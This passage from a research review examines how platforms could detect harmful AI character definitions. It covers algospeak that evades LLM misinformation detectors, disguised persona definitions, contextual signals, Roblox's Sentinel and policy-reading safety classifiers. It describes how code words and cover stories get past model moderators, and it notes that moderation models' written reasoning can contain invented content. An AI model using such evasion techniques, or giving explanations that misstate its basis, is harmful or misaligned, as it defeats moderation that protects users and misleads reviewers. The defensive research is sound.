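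Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure the trade-off. Algospeak is language altered so that automated moderation misses it but human readers still understand it. The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and had GPT-4o identify the words in each that mattered most to its verdict. One researcher then replaced these words step by step, starting with the most important, until about half of each sentence had changed. Five levels of disguise and seven kinds of replacement gave 700 altered sentences.

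Seven language models each did two tasks. In the detection task, they decided whether a sentence contained misinformation. In the understanding task, they tried to restore the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95 percent similar to the original.

The central finding is that heavier disguise lowers both detection and understanding. Detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise, and understanding in 33. Fillies and colleagues described the decline with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

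*P*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *d*₀)))

Here *d* is the level of disguise, *P* is the share of sentences that a model still detects or decodes, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. At *d* = *d*₀ the share is one half. The curve is nearly flat at first, drops quickly around *d*₀ and flattens again near zero. Fillies and colleagues use the halfway point to mark where most readers lose the meaning, and they expect it to come at a higher level of disguise for people who share more background knowledge.

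Detection and understanding did not fall at the same rate, as the estimated halfway points for three of the models show:

| Disguise | Model | Detection halves at level | Decoding halves at level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code words | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Code words | GPT-4o | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Code words | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Respelling into another word | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.3 | Not reached |
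| Respelling into another word | GPT-4o | 3.7 | Not reached |
| Respelling into another word | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.8 |

With code words, all seven models kept flagging sentences after they could no longer restore the missing words, probably because the rest of the sentence was enough to identify a familiar false claim. With respellings, Claude and GPT-4o could still restore the words at levels where they no longer flagged most of the sentences, so a model can read a disguised text correctly and still fail to flag it.

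The exact thresholds deserve little weight. Each curve is fitted to only six points, and the curves fit some kinds of disguise badly, especially simple misspellings, which barely affected the models' performance. For GPT-4o mini, the paper gives two different halfway points for detecting code words, 2.7 and 3.7. The sentences cover one topic in one language, and a researcher wrote them, not people trying to evade moderation.

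The study's largest gap is that it used language models instead of human readers. Real insiders might easily read a code that no model can decode. The scoring could also count a model as failing when it understood the message but chose a different word. The study supports the trade-off in general, but it does not show how much disguise a human community can tolerate.

### When the model is the audience

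Using models as readers is less of a weakness for character definitions than for coded posts. A coded post only needs human insiders to understand it, but a coded definition usually has to work on the model as well, because the model writes the character's replies. If the model takes a code word literally, the persona will behave accordingly and the author will not get the character they wanted.

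This may favour the detector. Human insiders can share knowledge that no moderator has, but someone writing a definition can rely only on what the model has learned or what the prompt explains. A reviewer can use the same model with the same prompt, so a code that works on the persona should also be readable in review. The experiments above did not test this argument, because they used words, posts, reviews and single sentences, and none of them ran a character.

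In the formula that Fillies and colleagues use for the writer's aim, the writer tries to maximize *U*(1 − *D*), where *U* is the chance that the audience understands a message and *D* is the chance that the detector flags it. When the audience is human insiders, *U* can stay near 1 while *D* falls towards 0, so the product can approach 1. But if the audience and the detector lose the meaning at exactly the same rate, *U* equals *D*, and the product can't exceed one quarter.

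*U* and *D* can differ even when one model does both jobs. The respelled sentences show that a model can decode a text without flagging it, so a reviewer should ask the model what the definition means before asking whether it breaks a rule. The wording of these questions also matters, since GPT-3's answers varied a lot with the prompt. Some models also refuse to discuss the material. De Kock and colleagues received a few refusals when they asked for definitions, and Google's service blocked some of Kruk and colleagues' requests. A persona running on a less restricted model would not face these refusals.

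The lack of example posts, by contrast, may matter less than it seems. A reviewer's model may fail to explain a term because it is given only the character definition, but the persona's model is given little more. A term too obscure for both models will probably not steer the persona unless a background note or the sample dialogue explains it, in which case the reviewer needs the whole assembled prompt.

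Researchers could test this directly by taking definitions that contain known code words, asking the underlying model to explain each one, and then checking whether the persona acts on the coded meaning. If the argument is right, the persona should rarely act on a meaning that the model could not explain.

Even if it passed that test, the argument would cover only characters that run on the same model as the reviewer. Programs such as SillyTavern let users choose their own model, and some models may have learned a community's language from its posts. De Kock and colleagues found that further training on the two forums improved a smaller model's ability to grade how radical a text was by up to 5.2 points. A general-purpose reviewer could miss what such a specialised model has learned.

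A model playing a persona can also repeat a coded term without decoding it. If the sample dialogue uses the term in a certain kind of reply, the model can imitate the pattern, and the user will supply the meaning. The code's real audience is then the human user, so the reviewer loses the advantage of a code that the model has to understand.

The same is true when the purpose is signalled somewhere the model never reads. A coded phrase in a JanitorAI biography, or a picture that insiders recognise, can tell people what the character is for, while the definition describes an ordinary strict coach or obedient companion. The model needs only that description to play the part. Reviewers can understand the coded phrase only if they have a current vocabulary of coded terms or know the community that uses it.

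Finally, a definition may ask only for a character who follows the user's lead and never breaks role, leaving the user to introduce the harmful subject in the first message. Such a definition contains no coded words, so even perfect decoding would not reveal the harmful purpose.

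## Using the circumstances around a text to judge it

A definition that only tells a character to follow the user's lead has no hidden meaning for a reader to find. Moderators on social networks often face similar posts, whose wording is harmless in itself, and judge them by who published them, how they spread and what appears next to them. The same kinds of evidence exist for characters and can distinguish the rowers' coach from its twin, which is impossible from the definition alone. This evidence can also make some innocent people look suspicious.

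### Actors, behaviour and content

Investigators of online propaganda commonly divide this evidence the way François (2019) did in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, which separated the people behind a deceptive campaign from the techniques they use to spread it and from the messages themselves. A manipulative actor hides who they are and what they want, as when a military intelligence service invents an online persona. Deceptive behaviour makes a few people look like many, for example through automated accounts or paid engagement. Every user can see the content, and François suggests that this is why regulators have concentrated on it.

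A platform can act on how accounts behave without judging what they post. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated with one another and used fake accounts. The company said it was acting on their behaviour, not their posts. A later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs among the posts, but Facebook had not needed to rule on those.

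Some evidence also takes longer to emerge than other evidence. In September 2014, a group of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the story as a hoax. Evidence that the accounts had worked together emerged later, and platforms and the US government took several years to name the Russian organisation that ran them.

Alexandre Alaphilippe proposed adding distribution to the scheme, according to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*, and Pamment added degree and effect in *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework*. Distribution matters a great deal for characters, because the two coaches differ mainly in where their owners share the link.

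For a character, the actor is the creator, and the content is the definition with its name, picture and tags. Behaviour includes publishing dozens of similar characters in an hour or re-uploading one that was removed. These categories fit characters imperfectly because François was writing about deception. A creator who openly shares a harsh coach character under their usual name may do harm without deceiving anyone.

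### When a picture changes the meaning

Sometimes what appears beside a text determines whether it is harmful. For example, a compliment on how someone smells is friendly with a picture of roses but insulting with a picture of a skunk. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) used pairs like this to test automated detectors on memes, which combine a picture with a caption.

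The Facebook researchers started with more than a million images from public groups. They discarded duplicates, images that were not memes, and memes with slurs or other openly banned content. Annotators rebuilt the remaining memes with licensed stock pictures and rated how hateful they were. For each hateful meme, they looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that would make it harmless. The finished set contains 10,000 memes, and annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each.

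A detector that reads only the caption must mislabel either the skunk meme or the roses meme, because the two have the same caption. On a test set in which half the memes were hateful, a caption-only model labelled 62.8 percent correctly. The best model that used both caption and picture reached 69.5 percent, and trained people reached 84.7 percent.

Those models are six years old, and current ones would probably do much better. Detectors had already improved in the competition Facebook ran with the data. A common measure there was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. The best original model had an AUC of 0.754, and the fourth-placed entry, described in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), reached 0.805 on a different set of memes.

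However, Das, Wahi and Li (2020) noticed in *Detecting Hate Speech in multi-modal Memes* that annotators had made most of the hateful memes harmless just by writing a caption that described the picture. A detector could therefore learn from these pairs to approve literal captions without identifying what made the original combinations hateful.

A similar test for characters would keep the definition fixed and change the picture, the opening scene or the place where the creator shared the link. Only one version in each pair would break the rule, as with the two coaches. A detector's results on these pairs would show whether it used the circumstances, which a test on openly labelled characters can't show.

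### Scoring a pattern across many messages

Some harm becomes visible only over time. In grooming, an adult gradually wins a child's trust in order to exploit the child, and many of the messages would be unremarkable between friends. Roblox, a gaming platform whose users exchange about six billion chat messages a day, built a system called Sentinel to detect grooming and has run it since late 2024. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) reported that the company published the code in August 2025, while facing lawsuits that accused it of doing too little to protect children.

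Roblox (2025) explains that Sentinel compares new messages with two collections of old ones. The first contains chat from Roblox users with a long record of normal activity and no safety violations, so it includes the slang that players use. The second contains excerpts from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment, and it needed only 13,000 examples in 2025.

The software converts each new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares this list with those in its collections of harmful and ordinary examples using cosine similarity, which treats two lists as arrows and gives 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. According to the code's manual, Roblox's *Sentinel* (2025), a message's score is the ratio of its similarity to the harmful examples to its similarity to the ordinary ones. Messages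 that resemble neither collection are dropped. Asking where someone is from scores as more suspicious than a greeting, but new friends ask this too, so one such message is not enough for a flag.

Next, Sentinel combines one user's recent scores. An average would hide a few worrying messages among hundreds of harmless ones, so the system uses skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of numbers is. In its standard form, the skewness of *n* scores with average *m* and standard deviation *s* is:

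skewness = (1/*n*) × the sum of ((*x* − *m*)/*s*)³ over all scores *x*

Because of the cube, one score far above the average counts for more than many scores slightly below it. The table shows three users with ten invented scores each.

| User | Scores | Average | Skewness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nine of 0.05, one of 0.95 | 0.14 | 2.67 |
| B | Five of 0.04, five of 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 |
| C | One of 0.05, nine of 0.95 | 0.86 | −2.67 |

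A and B have the same average, but only A's scores are skewed. If A sent 100 messages in the same proportions, the skewness would still be 2.67, so sending more messages does not by itself make a user look worse.

Skewness isn't enough by itself. Nearly all of User C's messages are suspicious, yet their skewness is negative because the harmless message is the exception. Roblox says that a strong overall similarity to the harmful examples can also trigger a flag. Skewness can also be high because of one stray match. A single score of 0.95 among 100 messages gives a skewness of 9.8, far more than ten such scores would. Roblox says that one message does not lead to human review, so the working system presumably applies other conditions too.

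Flagged cases go to trained analysts, typically former CIA or FBI agents or other experts. Their decisions supply new examples for the collections. The manual describes Sentinel as a way to find candidates for investigation, and Sentinel allows some false alarms so that it misses fewer real cases.

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Roblox attributes 35 percent of the cases it detected in that period to this approach. Sentinel evidently finds real cases, many of them before any user has complained. Its precision and recall remain unknown because Roblox does not report how many flags analysts dismissed or estimate how many cases Sentinel missed.

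In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, independent researchers Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined the rest of Roblox's chat moderation. They recorded about two million messages from four games in 2024 and 2025, used a language model to pick out suspicious conversations, and then read a selection themselves. The chat filter blocked isolated explicit terms but largely failed to detect harm that developed over a conversation. After it blocked their messages, some users spread their meaning over several lines. The study confirms that filtering one message at a time misses much of the harm, but it doesn't measure Sentinel, which alerts analysts and does not hide messages.

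ROOST, a community for open safety tools, has added Sentinel to its collection of models. A character platform could apply the same calculation to all of one creator's characters, or to all of one character's replies. But the calculation needs a reasonable number of items. It would be useless for a creator with two characters, because any two numbers have a skewness of zero.

### How much context improves accuracy

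More context should help a detector make fewer mistakes, but experimental results differ on how much it helps. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, used 7,388 English and Danish replies from social media. They trained four small language models to label each reply for hatefulness, constructive tone and agreement with the post it answered. One version of each model read only the reply, and another also read the earlier post. Adding the earlier post raised the best average F1 score only from 81.6 to 82.0 percent, and one model lost 2.0 points. On hateful replies, the best model's F1 rose from 65 to 67 percent, but another's fell from 55 to 37 percent.

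*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains on 153,144 Twitter replies. With the best combination of added features, F1 rose in all four models, including from 0.70 to 0.82 for BERT. Much of this gain may have little to do with context. Adding only the text of the earlier post made three models worse and left BERT's score unchanged, and the more useful features included measures of the reply's own tone. The labels also came from Perspective API, so the models were partly learning to predict how another classifier would score the reply.

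Account features such as follower counts added almost nothing in that study. But they described the person who received the reply, so the result has little bearing on whether a creator's history would help.

Earlier results are just as mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists studies in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, and others in which context made no difference or made detection worse. *Will I Get Hate Speech* (2025) reports that adding the author's profile and social connections to the text improved one system by 4 percent.

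Account evidence is much stronger when the question is about the account itself. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tried to tell bots from people among 2,432 Twitter accounts. Details such as the account's age and follower count gave an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for the text of posts and profiles. Adding the text to the account details raised the AUC only to 0.981. A character platform shouldn't expect figures this high, because an ordinary account can publish a harmful character.

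The choice of harmless examples also affects such scores. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that tests of bot detectors give inflated results when the harmless accounts are a random sample, and recommends including people who post as often as bots do. A test for character definitions should likewise include many strict but harmless coaches.

Large platforms may already give their models this kind of information. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) show an example review prompt at Meta that contains the content and the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. They do not report how accurate their models are without the account details.

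The small average gains in these studies are less discouraging than they look, because most replies can probably be judged by their wording alone. Context can change the verdict on only a minority, which includes the two coaches, and averaging over all replies makes its effect on that minority look small.

### Signals around a character

Several kinds of circumstantial evidence are available for characters, though no single company sees all of them. Each also has innocent explanations.

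| Signal | What a detector can check | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creator's history | Earlier removals and the themes of other characters | The creator writes horror |
| Tags | Whether they suggest something the description omits | The tag is a warning |
| Picture | Whether it contradicts the text, for example about age | The drawing style makes adults look young |
| Opening scene | What the first message invites the user to do | The story starts in a crisis |
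| Linked pages | What they contain and who else links to them | The page covers many subjects |
| Place where the link appears | The forum's topic and the accounts that share the link | Someone posted it as a warning |
| Near-copies | Similarity to characters the platform has removed | Both authors used the same template |
| User comments | What users say they do with the character | The commenters misuse it |

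Graphika's analysts found most of these signals. Some of the harmful characters linked to pages that listed more like them, and one creator's profile named the fan community its characters were for. Comments under some characters suggested that users were having prohibited conversations with them. Characters on the same theme also had different opening scenes. Some that dealt with self-harm began by talking about their own self-harm, while others drew the user into it from the start.

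Signals that the creator controls deserve more weight than those from other people. The creator chooses the tags, the picture and the opening scene, but anyone can write a comment or repost a link. Someone who wanted a rival's character removed could share it in a forum that makes it look harmful. The creator also chooses which pages to link to, but a linked page, like the malicious websites linked on the GPT Store, may reveal more about the creator than about the definition.

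Near-copies of removed definitions need particular care. A platform can store an embedding of every definition it removes and measure how similar each new one is, as Sentinel does with messages. This could catch someone who changes a few words and publishes the character again from a new account. But the comparison uses only the text, so if the platform had removed the eating-disorder coach, the rowers' coach would match it perfectly. The match would be better evidence if the two accounts also shared a linked page, or if the new account had appeared an hour after the removal.

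### Combining two signals about the coach

Bayes' rule shows how much several weak signals add up to. In its odds form, it multiplies the odds that a character is harmful by a likelihood ratio for each signal:

odds after the evidence = odds before × first ratio × second ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a signal appears with harmful copies as with harmless ones. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, 1 percent of all copies of the coach are harmful, so the odds are 1 to 99. A link to one copy appears in a network of accounts that promote eating disorders, which happens 20 times as often with harmful copies. The platform has also removed an earlier character by the same creator, which happens 5 times as often with harmful copies.

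(1/99) × 20 × 5 = 100/99

Odds of 100 to 99 give a probability of 100/199, or about 50 percent. The first signal alone would give 17 percent and the second alone 5 percent. The result also depends on how common harmful copies are. If one copy in 370 were harmful, which was the share of misused GPTs found on the GPT Store, both signals together would give 21 percent.

If 100 of 10,000 copies are harmful, the first signal might appear with 60 percent of the harmful copies and 3 percent of the harmless ones, and the second with 50 and 10 percent. If the signals are independent, 30 harmful copies and about 30 harmless ones would have both, so a reviewer who examined all 60 would find that about half were harmless. Another 20 harmful copies would have neither signal, perhaps because their creators are new and share the link privately.

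Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. Among harmless copies, for example, the first signal must not make the second more likely. This is doubtful here, since a member of a recovery group might post the link in the network to warn others and might also have lost an earlier character because it dealt with the same subject.

If the second signal appears with 25 percent of the harmless copies that already have the first, instead of 10 percent, about 74 harmless copies have both signals, along with the same 30 harmful ones. The second ratio falls from 5 to 2, and the probability that a copy with both signals is harmful falls from 50 to 29 percent.

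| Second signal | Its ratio once the first is known | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent of the first | 5 | 50% |
| Partly overlapping | 2 | 29% |
| Adds nothing new | 1 | 17% |

The last row would apply if, for example, the platform had removed the earlier character only because its link had appeared in the same network, since the platform would then be counting one fact twice. Dependence between the two signals can also raise the probability, if they tend to occur together mainly among harmful creators. A platform would do better to count how often signals occur together in cases it has already reviewed than to multiply ratios it measured separately.

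### Guilt by association

The rowers' trainer could fairly call this guilt by association, since strangers might share the link in a harmful network without the trainer's involvement. Even membership of such a community is, on its own, a poor guide to what a particular creator intends, because members' views differ. Graphika found that members of Reddit forums for adult role-play agreed that minors should stay off these platforms, and some thought that sexualised child characters went too far. Contributors to 4chan's technology board, where people have long discussed creating such characters, showed little concern.

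Patterns of sharing can mislead as well. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) describes how hard it is to tell an organised campaign from the spontaneous behaviour of an online crowd. Fifty accounts that share the same coach within a day may be working together, or they may have seen the same post. François adds that anonymity helps vulnerable people take part in public debate, so a platform shouldn't treat an anonymous account as suspicious in itself.

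These are good reasons not to remove a character on such signals alone. At a probability of 50 percent, a platform that removed every flagged coach would be wrong half the time. A closer look requires much less certainty, and Sentinel's flags lead to a closer look. A reviewer could open the thread where the link to the coach appeared and see who posted it, and whether members were recommending the character or warning against it. That would be more direct evidence about the coach and its creator than their associations are.

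Even a closer look can intrude on privacy, since it may involve reading private conversations. If a platform counts past flags as part of a creator's history, every review also makes the next one more likely, even when reviewers find nothing wrong. Counting only confirmed violations would prevent this, provided that creators can appeal against mistaken ones. Similarly, if analysts mostly see cases that the detector has flagged, their decisions will mostly add training examples of what it already recognises. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged characters as well would give the platform some idea of what the detector misses.

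## Checking a definition against a written policy

A reviewer needs a rule to judge a character by. Platforms write these rules as policies, but conventional automated detectors use them only indirectly. Newer language models can take a written policy and a text and estimate whether the text breaks the policy. This could suit character platforms, because they can write a rule for a new kind of character without first collecting thousands of examples. The evidence for how well this works comes mostly from user requests and social media posts.

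### From fixed categories to written rules

A conventional moderation classifier learns to tell violations from other texts by training on thousands of examples that people have labeled according to a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier's input never includes the policy. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy means retraining it.

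Its categories are also fixed, so a classifier trained on hate speech and violence has no category for a coach who pushes users to eat too little. Even on familiar categories, results vary with the data. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, tested two widely used moderators on posts and comments from ten older datasets. OpenAI's moderation service had an average F1 of 0.77 across the safe and unsafe classes, and Meta's Llama Guard had 0.74. The researchers' own model reached 0.89, but they had trained it on other texts from the same collection.

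The alternative is to put the policy in the prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model receives the policy and the content, sometimes with a few examples, and returns a verdict. Moderators can then change the rule by editing the prompt. But they lose the protection of a large set of labelled examples, where individual mistakes tend to average out, so the prompt has to express the whole rule correctly. Models can miss an implied exception that a human reviewer would understand. Their answers can also change when someone turns paragraphs into bullet points or changes the capitalisation. A platform therefore still needs some labelled cases to check that a prompt has the intended effect.

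In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models trained to apply whatever policy they are given. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right for all of them. The larger model got 46.3 percent right, slightly more than the general-purpose GPT-5 with reasoning (43.2 percent). Scoring this way gives low figures even when a model is fairly accurate on each policy. With five policies and independent errors, 86 percent accuracy on each would give 47 percent overall. Errors accumulate as rules are added, and Machlovi and colleagues found that another moderator, ShieldGemma, gave scores too low to be useful when they combined several rules in one instruction. Checking one rule at a time avoids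 this problem but takes more computing.

The larger model's F1 scores were 0.83 and 0.79 on two public test sets. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. A policy-reading model is therefore most useful for new or rarely broken rules, for which a platform has few examples.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*) is much smaller and can also examine images. Its average F1 was 0.85 on two test sets with custom policies, and it took about 33 milliseconds per text when it gave no explanation. Its input has fields for a user's message, an image, a chatbot's reply and a policy, but not for a system prompt, so a platform would have to put a character definition in the field for the user's message.

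### The probability of a violation

Liu and colleagues, who studied moderation at Meta, express the task as a conditional probability. The model's input *q* consists of an instruction *I*, a policy *P* and the content *C*. From these, the model estimates

*p* = Pr(violation | *I*, *P*, *C*)

and the system flags the content if *p* is at least a threshold *τ*. For a character, *I* might ask whether the definition breaks the rule, *P* would be the rule, and *C* would be the definition. The platform chooses *τ* using labelled examples, since a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more violations.

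A threshold is useful only if doubtful cases get intermediate values. Models that write out their reasoning before answering tend to give values close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually already contains the conclusion. To correct this, Liu and colleagues consider all the reasoning *r* that the model might have written:

Pr(violation | *q*) = sum over all *r* of Pr(violation | *r*, *q*) × Pr(*r* | *q*)

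The system runs the model several times and averages the scores. If five runs give 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.03 and 0.02, the average is 0.60, which suggests that the case is doubtful even though each run gave a score close to 0 or 1. On one of Meta's tasks, averaging increased recall by up to five percentage points at 90 percent precision, and four runs were enough for the full gain.

On a different task, the researchers had the model give a first verdict, answer narrower questions, such as whether the content included a link, and then give a final verdict. This change in the order of the answers raised recall at 90 percent precision from 5 to 59 percent. For a character definition, the narrower questions might be whether the character sets goals for the user and whether any two fields contradict each other about age.

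Liu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and learns from a score for each, often worked as well with a few hundred examples as conventional training did with tens of thousands. In one experiment, training on 61 examples where the untrained model's answers varied gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 examples. This is encouraging for characters, because a platform may have few confirmed disguised definitions to learn from.

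### What reasoning adds and costs

Written reasoning lets a model work through a policy's conditions one by one, and it gives a human reviewer something to check. Its effect on accuracy is mixed. Nemotron's average F1 with custom policies was the same with and without reasoning, but reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 in a scenario about games and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about film.

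In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide for each policy whether to reason before answering. They tested it and gpt-oss-safeguard on user messages paired with policies that were not in their model's training data.

| Model and setting | F1 on new policies | Average seconds per item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 0.867 | 8.1 |
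| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 0.866 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 0.777 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 0.866 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 0.882 | 11.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when it predicts difficulty | 0.882 | 7.5 |

gpt-oss-safeguard made more mistakes at high reasoning effort than at low effort, and took nearly eight times as long.

Borderline items account for most of the difficulty. Kazemi Rad and colleagues rated the difficulty of each pair of message and policy by how well three models agreed on the verdict. AdaGuard's F1 was 0.90 on easy pairs but only 0.64 on hard ones. Reasoning helped mainly with the hard pairs, where it added 7 to 9 points in earlier versions of the model. Towards the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23 percent of the cases in which the model used it, but made a right one wrong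 in about 17 percent.

The written explanation may also be unreliable. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for its final verdict, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and became nearly empty. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can include invented content that does not match the policy they are applying. A reviewer should therefore check that an explanation refers to the actual rule and to words that appear in the definition.

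Reasoning also takes a lot of computing. In some launches, OpenAI used up to 16 percent of its total computing for safety reasoning, according to its announcement. In some areas it reduces the load by using small, fast classifiers to select content for the reasoning model. This arrangement is weak against disguised character definitions, because any that the less capable classifiers label harmless never reach the reasoning model.

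A character platform may be able to skip the first step, because it has far fewer definitions than chat messages and each definition shapes many conversations. At eight seconds per definition, 100 machines like the one in Kazemi Rad and colleagues' test would take about 17 days to review the 18 million characters reported for Character.AI. Long definitions would take more time than the test messages did, but processing many definitions at once would save time.

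### Stating the intent first

People who disguise a harmful request often use a cover story, such as writing a novel or teaching a lesson. A model that judges the prompt immediately may respond to the story instead of the request. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tried to prevent this by training classifiers to state what the user wants before judging the request.

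The AIMS dataset contains 1,275 requests, chosen because they were borderline. The researchers ran three small classifiers on an existing collection of requests and kept those with an average estimated probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then wrote one sentence about what each user was trying to obtain and labelled the request as safe or harmful.

People found these requests hard to judge. On requests that more than one student labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect. The students' labels also contradicted the collection's original labels for 27.5 percent of the requests. An F1 score on these requests therefore partly measures agreement with a particular group of annotators.

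The clearest evidence that stating the intent helps comes from training Llama 3.1 8B in two ways on the same requests. Its average F1 on two other datasets was 0.75 when it was trained to state the intent before giving the label, compared with 0.67 when it was trained to give only the label.

The best version used reinforcement learning. Its reward depended on the label and on whether another language model judged that the stated intent matched the student's sentence. A comparison version also stated an intent but was rewarded only for the label and the format. The table shows the average F1 over five test sets and the results for two of them, WildGuardTest and XSTest. WildGuardTest includes requests written to get past safeguards, and XSTest checks whether a model wrongly flags harmless requests.

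| Model | Average | WildGuardTest | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, no extra training | 0.815 | 0.880 | 0.920 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.807 | 0.871 | 0.944 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for the label | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for label and intent | 0.836 | 0.863 | 0.958 |

The intent reward produced the highest average score, but it helped more with avoiding false alarms than with detecting disguised harm. The score on WildGuardTest fell slightly. The high average is therefore only weak evidence that the method would find more disguised definitions.

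The errors show why disguised harm is still hard to detect. In the simplest version trained on intents, 69 percent of the mistakes on WildGuardTest were harmful requests labelled safe, often because the stated intent repeated the cover story. In other cases, the model correctly described a harmless goal but still called the request harmful because of a single word. Three more advanced versions each corrected some of these mistakes, but around 30 percent remained wrong in all three.

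"Intent" also has a narrow meaning here. Ferrao and colleagues told the students to infer it only from the text and not to guess at the user's real motives. In that sense, the two nutrition coaches have the same intent because their definitions are identical.

### Written rules and past decisions

A written rule rarely settles every case, so human moderators also consider how they decided similar ones. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) measured what such precedents add for two System One Models, Jev and Laya. These models accept written context, as language models do, but return a choice and a probability without any explanation. Mazzoni and Failla gave them written rules, the five most similar past decisions, or both.

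The most useful borderline items were pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion. One comment in each pair broke a community's rule, and the benchmark treated the other as compliant. An answer was correct only if the model named the broken rule or rightly found none. Jev's results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Test | Written rules only | Rules and past decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
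| Reddit pairs from six large communities | 52.7 | 65.1 |
| Reddit pairs from a wider range of communities | 48.4 | 53.6 |
| Sentences judged by Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 |

A model that always answered that no rule was broken would have scored 50 percent on the Reddit pairs. On the wider set, GPT-5.2 reached 57.7 percent with its best selection of context. Jev, given only the rules, scored slightly below 50 percent on that set, partly because it also had to name the right rule. Scores on Facebook's policy were low for a similar reason. The policy has 41 parts, and Jev, given only the rules, recognised 98 percent of the violations but often chose the wrong part.

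Past decisions helped Jev in all three tests. They helped Laya much less and made its results slightly worse on the six large communities, so the benefit depends on the model.

Jev's confidence was also less useful for borderline items. On the wider set of Reddit pairs, with both rules and precedents, 41 percent of its answers had a confidence of at least 0.8, and about a third of those were wrong. On Bluesky posts, which it only had to label safe or unsafe, 72 percent of its answers were that confident, and about 6 percent of those were wrong. A platform that accepted confident verdicts without human review would make far more mistakes on the Reddit pairs than on the Bluesky posts.

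Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that no prompt can replace the process around a rule. Moderators discuss difficult cases, members appeal decisions, and a community's use of words changes. They also warn that communities may start to word their rules for the model instead of for their members. They conclude that models should assist human decisions and not make them alone. Mazzoni and Failla's results support part of this argument, since past decisions evidently contain information that the written rules leave out, though using them as precedents can also preserve old mistakes.

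### Why a definition is a hard input

None of these studies reports a result for system prompts or character definitions.

| Study | What the models judged |
| --- | --- |
| Machlovi and colleagues | Social media posts and comments |
| Liu and colleagues | Content from Meta's services |
| OpenAI | Messages to a chatbot, an older moderation dataset and internal test texts |
| Singh and colleagues | User messages, images and chatbot replies |
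| Kazemi Rad and colleagues | User messages, including some paired with synthetic policies |
| Ferrao and colleagues | User requests |
| Mazzoni and Failla | Social media posts and comments, and sentences matched to Facebook's rules |

A definition is probably harder to judge than these inputs, partly because it usually makes no request. A prompt in AIMS casts the model as a sharpshooter in a dystopia and then asks for tips on aiming in a video game. The annotator labelled it completely safe because the request at the end made the purpose clear. A character definition would stop after describing the sharpshooter, and the request would come later from someone else. A classifier trained to identify what the user wants would have to predict who the user will be.

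A definition may also describe a bad person for a legitimate reason. A murderer in a detective story, for example, may have a cruel personality, violent memories and no remorse. A reviewing model that applies a policy against promoting violence could flag all of these details if the policy does not distinguish what a character is like from what the character does to the user. It is more useful for the model to check what the persona will encourage, teach or help the user to do. The personality field may be nearly the same for a villain who threatens a fictional rival and a villain who urges the user to hurt someone.

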